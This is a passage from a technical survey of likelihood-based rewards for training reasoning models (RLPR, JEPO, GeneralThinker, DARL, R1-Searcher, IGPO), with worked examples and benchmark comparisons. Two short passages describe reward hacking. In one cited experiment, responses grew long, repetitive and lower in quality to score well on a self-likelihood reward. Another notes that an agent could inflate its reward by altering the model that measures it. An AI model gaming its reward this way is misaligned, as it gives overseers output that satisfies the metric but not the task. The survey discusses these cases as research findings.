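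Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the start of the collapse to the untrained models, in which longer reasoning tended to make the reference answer less probable than shorter reasoning on the same question. The reward therefore favoured shorter reasoning from the first update. On the short-answer problems, the reasoning also shrank at first but then recovered. Kwiatkowski and colleagues can't fully explain the difference, but they suggest that long answers may leave the model room to reason internally while writing them.

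Several remedies kept the reasoning longer without making it useful. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty for short reasoning both lowered the probability of the references. In another attempt, the researchers first trained the model to predict references that followed its own reasoning. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the results were no better than those of likelihood training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes NOVER, which gives shorter reasoning a bonus only if it also lowers the reference's perplexity.

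More training might help. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tested JEPO, a method that Tang and colleagues published in 2025. JEPO rewards a whole group of $G$ attempts with

$$\log \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} p_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_i)$$

Taking the logarithm after averaging, as JEPO does, reduces the penalty for attempts that settle on one answer. Suppose two of four attempts settle on April and two on May, and each gives its own month a probability of 0.95 and the other month 0.02. Whichever month is right, the average of the four log-probabilities is −1.98, while JEPO's reward is −0.72, almost as good as the −0.69 for giving each month 50% in every attempt. In tests by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, JEPO did about as well as the simpler log-probability reward. In tests by Tang and colleagues, JEPO beat likelihood training on long answers, but they trained for about ten times as long and with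 larger batches.

### RLPR: averaging over tokens

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the reference answer's token probabilities instead of multiplying them, because a single unexpected word can sharply lower the product. If the model would have used a synonym, it gives the reference's word a low probability even though its reasoning was right. The paper compares token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The product is five times as large in the second case (0.0315 against 0.0063), while the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55.

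The method also subtracts the average probability that the reference gets without any reasoning, so that the model isn't rewarded just because a reference is easy to predict. Negative results count as 0.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics, with no limit on the length of the reference answers. With averaging, the model scored 55.4% on TheoremQA and 56.5% on Minerva, two sets of technical questions. With the product, it scored 33.5% and 34.2%, below its scores of 41.4% and 37.6% before this training. Averaging was therefore needed once the data included long references. The mean score of *RLPR* over seven tests was 53.6%, compared with 52.6% for a rule-based reward, 52.0% for a model judge and 49.4% for VeriFree.

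Yu and colleagues also had people label sampled responses as right or wrong, then checked how often each reward scored a right response above a wrong one. On general questions, the rule-based checker did so 61% of the time and the model judge 69%, with ties counting as half. Gupta and Joshi put the figure for the averaged probability at about 90%. The test covered 50 general questions and a model that hadn't trained on this reward, so the agreement might not hold under heavy optimisation.

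### GeneralThinker: credit for individual tokens

*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, May 2026) compared rewarding the log-probability of the reference answer with rewarding exact match, using the same 21,204 questions and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It treated the reward as a fixed number, which removes the likelihood term from the gradient. Any improvement therefore came from rewarding better reasoning rather than from training on the references directly.

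| Training | Mathematics and science, seven tests | General knowledge, four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| Exact match | 31.5 | 34.6 |
| Log-probability | 31.5 | 36.4 |
| *GeneralThinker* | 34.0 | 37.0 |

The log-probability had no advantage in mathematics and science but gained 1.8 points on general knowledge, where it won on all four tests.

The full method also divides the credit among the tokens of the reasoning. The program shows the model the reference answer and recomputes the probability of each reasoning token. It then compares these probabilities with the ones the starting model gives without the answer, and tokens that have become more likely get a larger share of the credit. A limit stops this adjustment from turning a reward into a penalty.

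The evidence for this refinement is weaker than the averages suggest. More than half of the 2.5-point gain in mathematics and science comes from AMC23, a 40-question test on which the model got four more right. The results also depend on the refinement's strength setting. At the three other strengths Piao and Park tried, the general-knowledge average was between 34.0% and 35.0%, lower than with the log-probability alone.

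### R1-Searcher's comparison with fine-tuning

*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares search agents trained with an F1 reward to agents trained by fine-tuning, a different kind of likelihood training. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the F1-trained agent averaged 60.6% on cover exact match over three sets of multi-hop questions, and the fine-tuned one averaged 50.1%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 58.2% and 48.2%.

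The fine-tuned copy was trained to imitate 4,768 complete transcripts from another model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which contained reasoning and searches as well as answers. Likelihood training raises the probability of everything in those transcripts, including any poor reasoning or searches. The F1-trained agent instead made 16 attempts at each of 8,148 questions and could find better ways to search. The 10.5-point gap therefore doesn't measure how rewarding F1 compares with rewarding the likelihood of the reference answer, because the two runs also differ in their data, the amount of practice and the text they train on.

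Song and colleagues found that the fine-tuned agent searched at worse moments and relied more on memory. When asked when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died, it identified the king from memory as George III, then searched for the date of his death. The F1-trained agent first searched for the king's name and found William IV.

Part of the gap also comes from style. On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned agent trailed by 21 points on exact match but by 16 on cover exact match, so it more often surrounded the reference with extra words. Chang and colleagues made a fairer comparison, with similar references and equal updates, and found no clear advantage for the BLEU reward over fine-tuning.

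### Likelihood rewards as proxies

None of the likelihood rewards scores the answer the model wrote, so padding that answer or listing candidates in it doesn't raise the reward. The methods differ in whether training discourages these habits. VeriFree trains the model's answers only on the references, which aren't padded. *RLPR* reinforces the whole response when the reasoning is good, including the model's own answer, so it neither rewards nor penalizes padding.

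This protection depends on measuring the likelihood of the reference answer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded the likelihood of the model's own response, as long as the response followed the user's formatting instructions. Predictable text scores well on that measure. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, and their quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

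The preference for the reference's wording remains. Consider the Warriors question again, with the reference "Golden State Warriors team of 2017" after normalisation. For simplicity, let each word be one token, and suppose that an expected word has a probability of 0.95 and an unexpected one 0.01. If the reasoning leads to a shorter answer, let "of" and "2017" have 0.90 each once "team" is in place:

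| Answer that the reasoning leads to | Probability | Log-probability | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden State Warriors team of 2017 (right) | 0.74 | −0.31 | 0.95 |
| Golden State Warriors team of 2016 (wrong) | 0.008 | −4.86 | 0.79 |
| Golden State Warriors (right) | 0.007 | −4.97 | 0.78 |

All three rewards score the answer with the wrong year slightly above the shorter correct answer, as F1 does. The reference continues with "team" where the shorter answer would stop, and the low probability of that word reduces the reward as much as a wrong year does. Averaging makes both penalties small, so an answer with one decisive word wrong still scores high, as it does under F1. The likelihood term can reduce the problem over time by teaching the model how references are usually phrased, but it can't teach the model to predict arbitrary wording.

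Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *DARL* that *RLPR* and similar methods overfit to the reference's wording. Their reward adds a bonus when the model's own answer is less probable than the reference, but not by too much. The idea is that two answers with similar probabilities after the same reasoning probably agree. To test this, they had a language model reword reference answers and checked 2,000 of the results by hand. A model trained with *DARL* gave these reworded answers a higher probability than one trained with *RLPR* did.

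*DARL* scored 3.35 points higher than *RLPR* on writing tasks, where varied wording should matter most. It averaged 51.3% on six reasoning tests, against 50.0% for *RLPR*, but nearly all of that gain came from AIME 24, a set of 30 competition problems. The bonus can also reward wrong answers, since a wrong answer can have a probability close to the reference's.

A likelihood reward helps less when the reference itself is wrong. With the misspelled reference "eddieredmayne", it has one advantage over F1, because reasoning that identifies Eddie Redmayne probably makes the misspelling more likely than reasoning that settles on another actor. But the likelihood term also trains the model to write the misspelling. If the reference names the wrong person, the reward favours reasoning that leads to that person, and more training on the same data will not correct this.

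### Has anyone compared them with F1?

The baselines in these experiments were exact match, other rule-based checks and model judges. There seems to be no published experiment that trains the same model's final answers on F1 in one run and on the likelihood of the reference answer in another.

The nearest work combines the two. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, train a search agent on the F1 of its final answer and add a reward for each earlier turn. That reward is the rise in the average token log-probability of the reference:

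$$r_t = \frac{1}{T}\Big[\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x, o_{\le t}) - \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x, o_{\le t-1})\Big]$$

where $o_{\le t}$ is everything in the transcript up to turn $t$. Suppose the reference is a single token whose probability rises from 0.02 to 0.10 after one search and to 0.60 after the next. The searches earn 1.61 and 1.79. An agent can therefore learn which searches helped even if every answer in its group has an F1 of 0.

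Wang and colleagues report higher F1 scores on seven question sets than those of earlier agents trained only on their final answers. This suggests that the likelihood of the reference answer is a useful addition to F1 for judging searches, but it doesn't show that likelihood could replace F1 for judging answers.

Two later methods change how the gain is measured. *IG-Search* (2026) compares the retrieved documents with random ones and averages over all valid answers to a question. *CIGPO* (2026) computes the probabilities with a frozen copy of the model, so the agent can't raise its reward by changing the model that measures it. It also keeps the F1 reward for the final answer.
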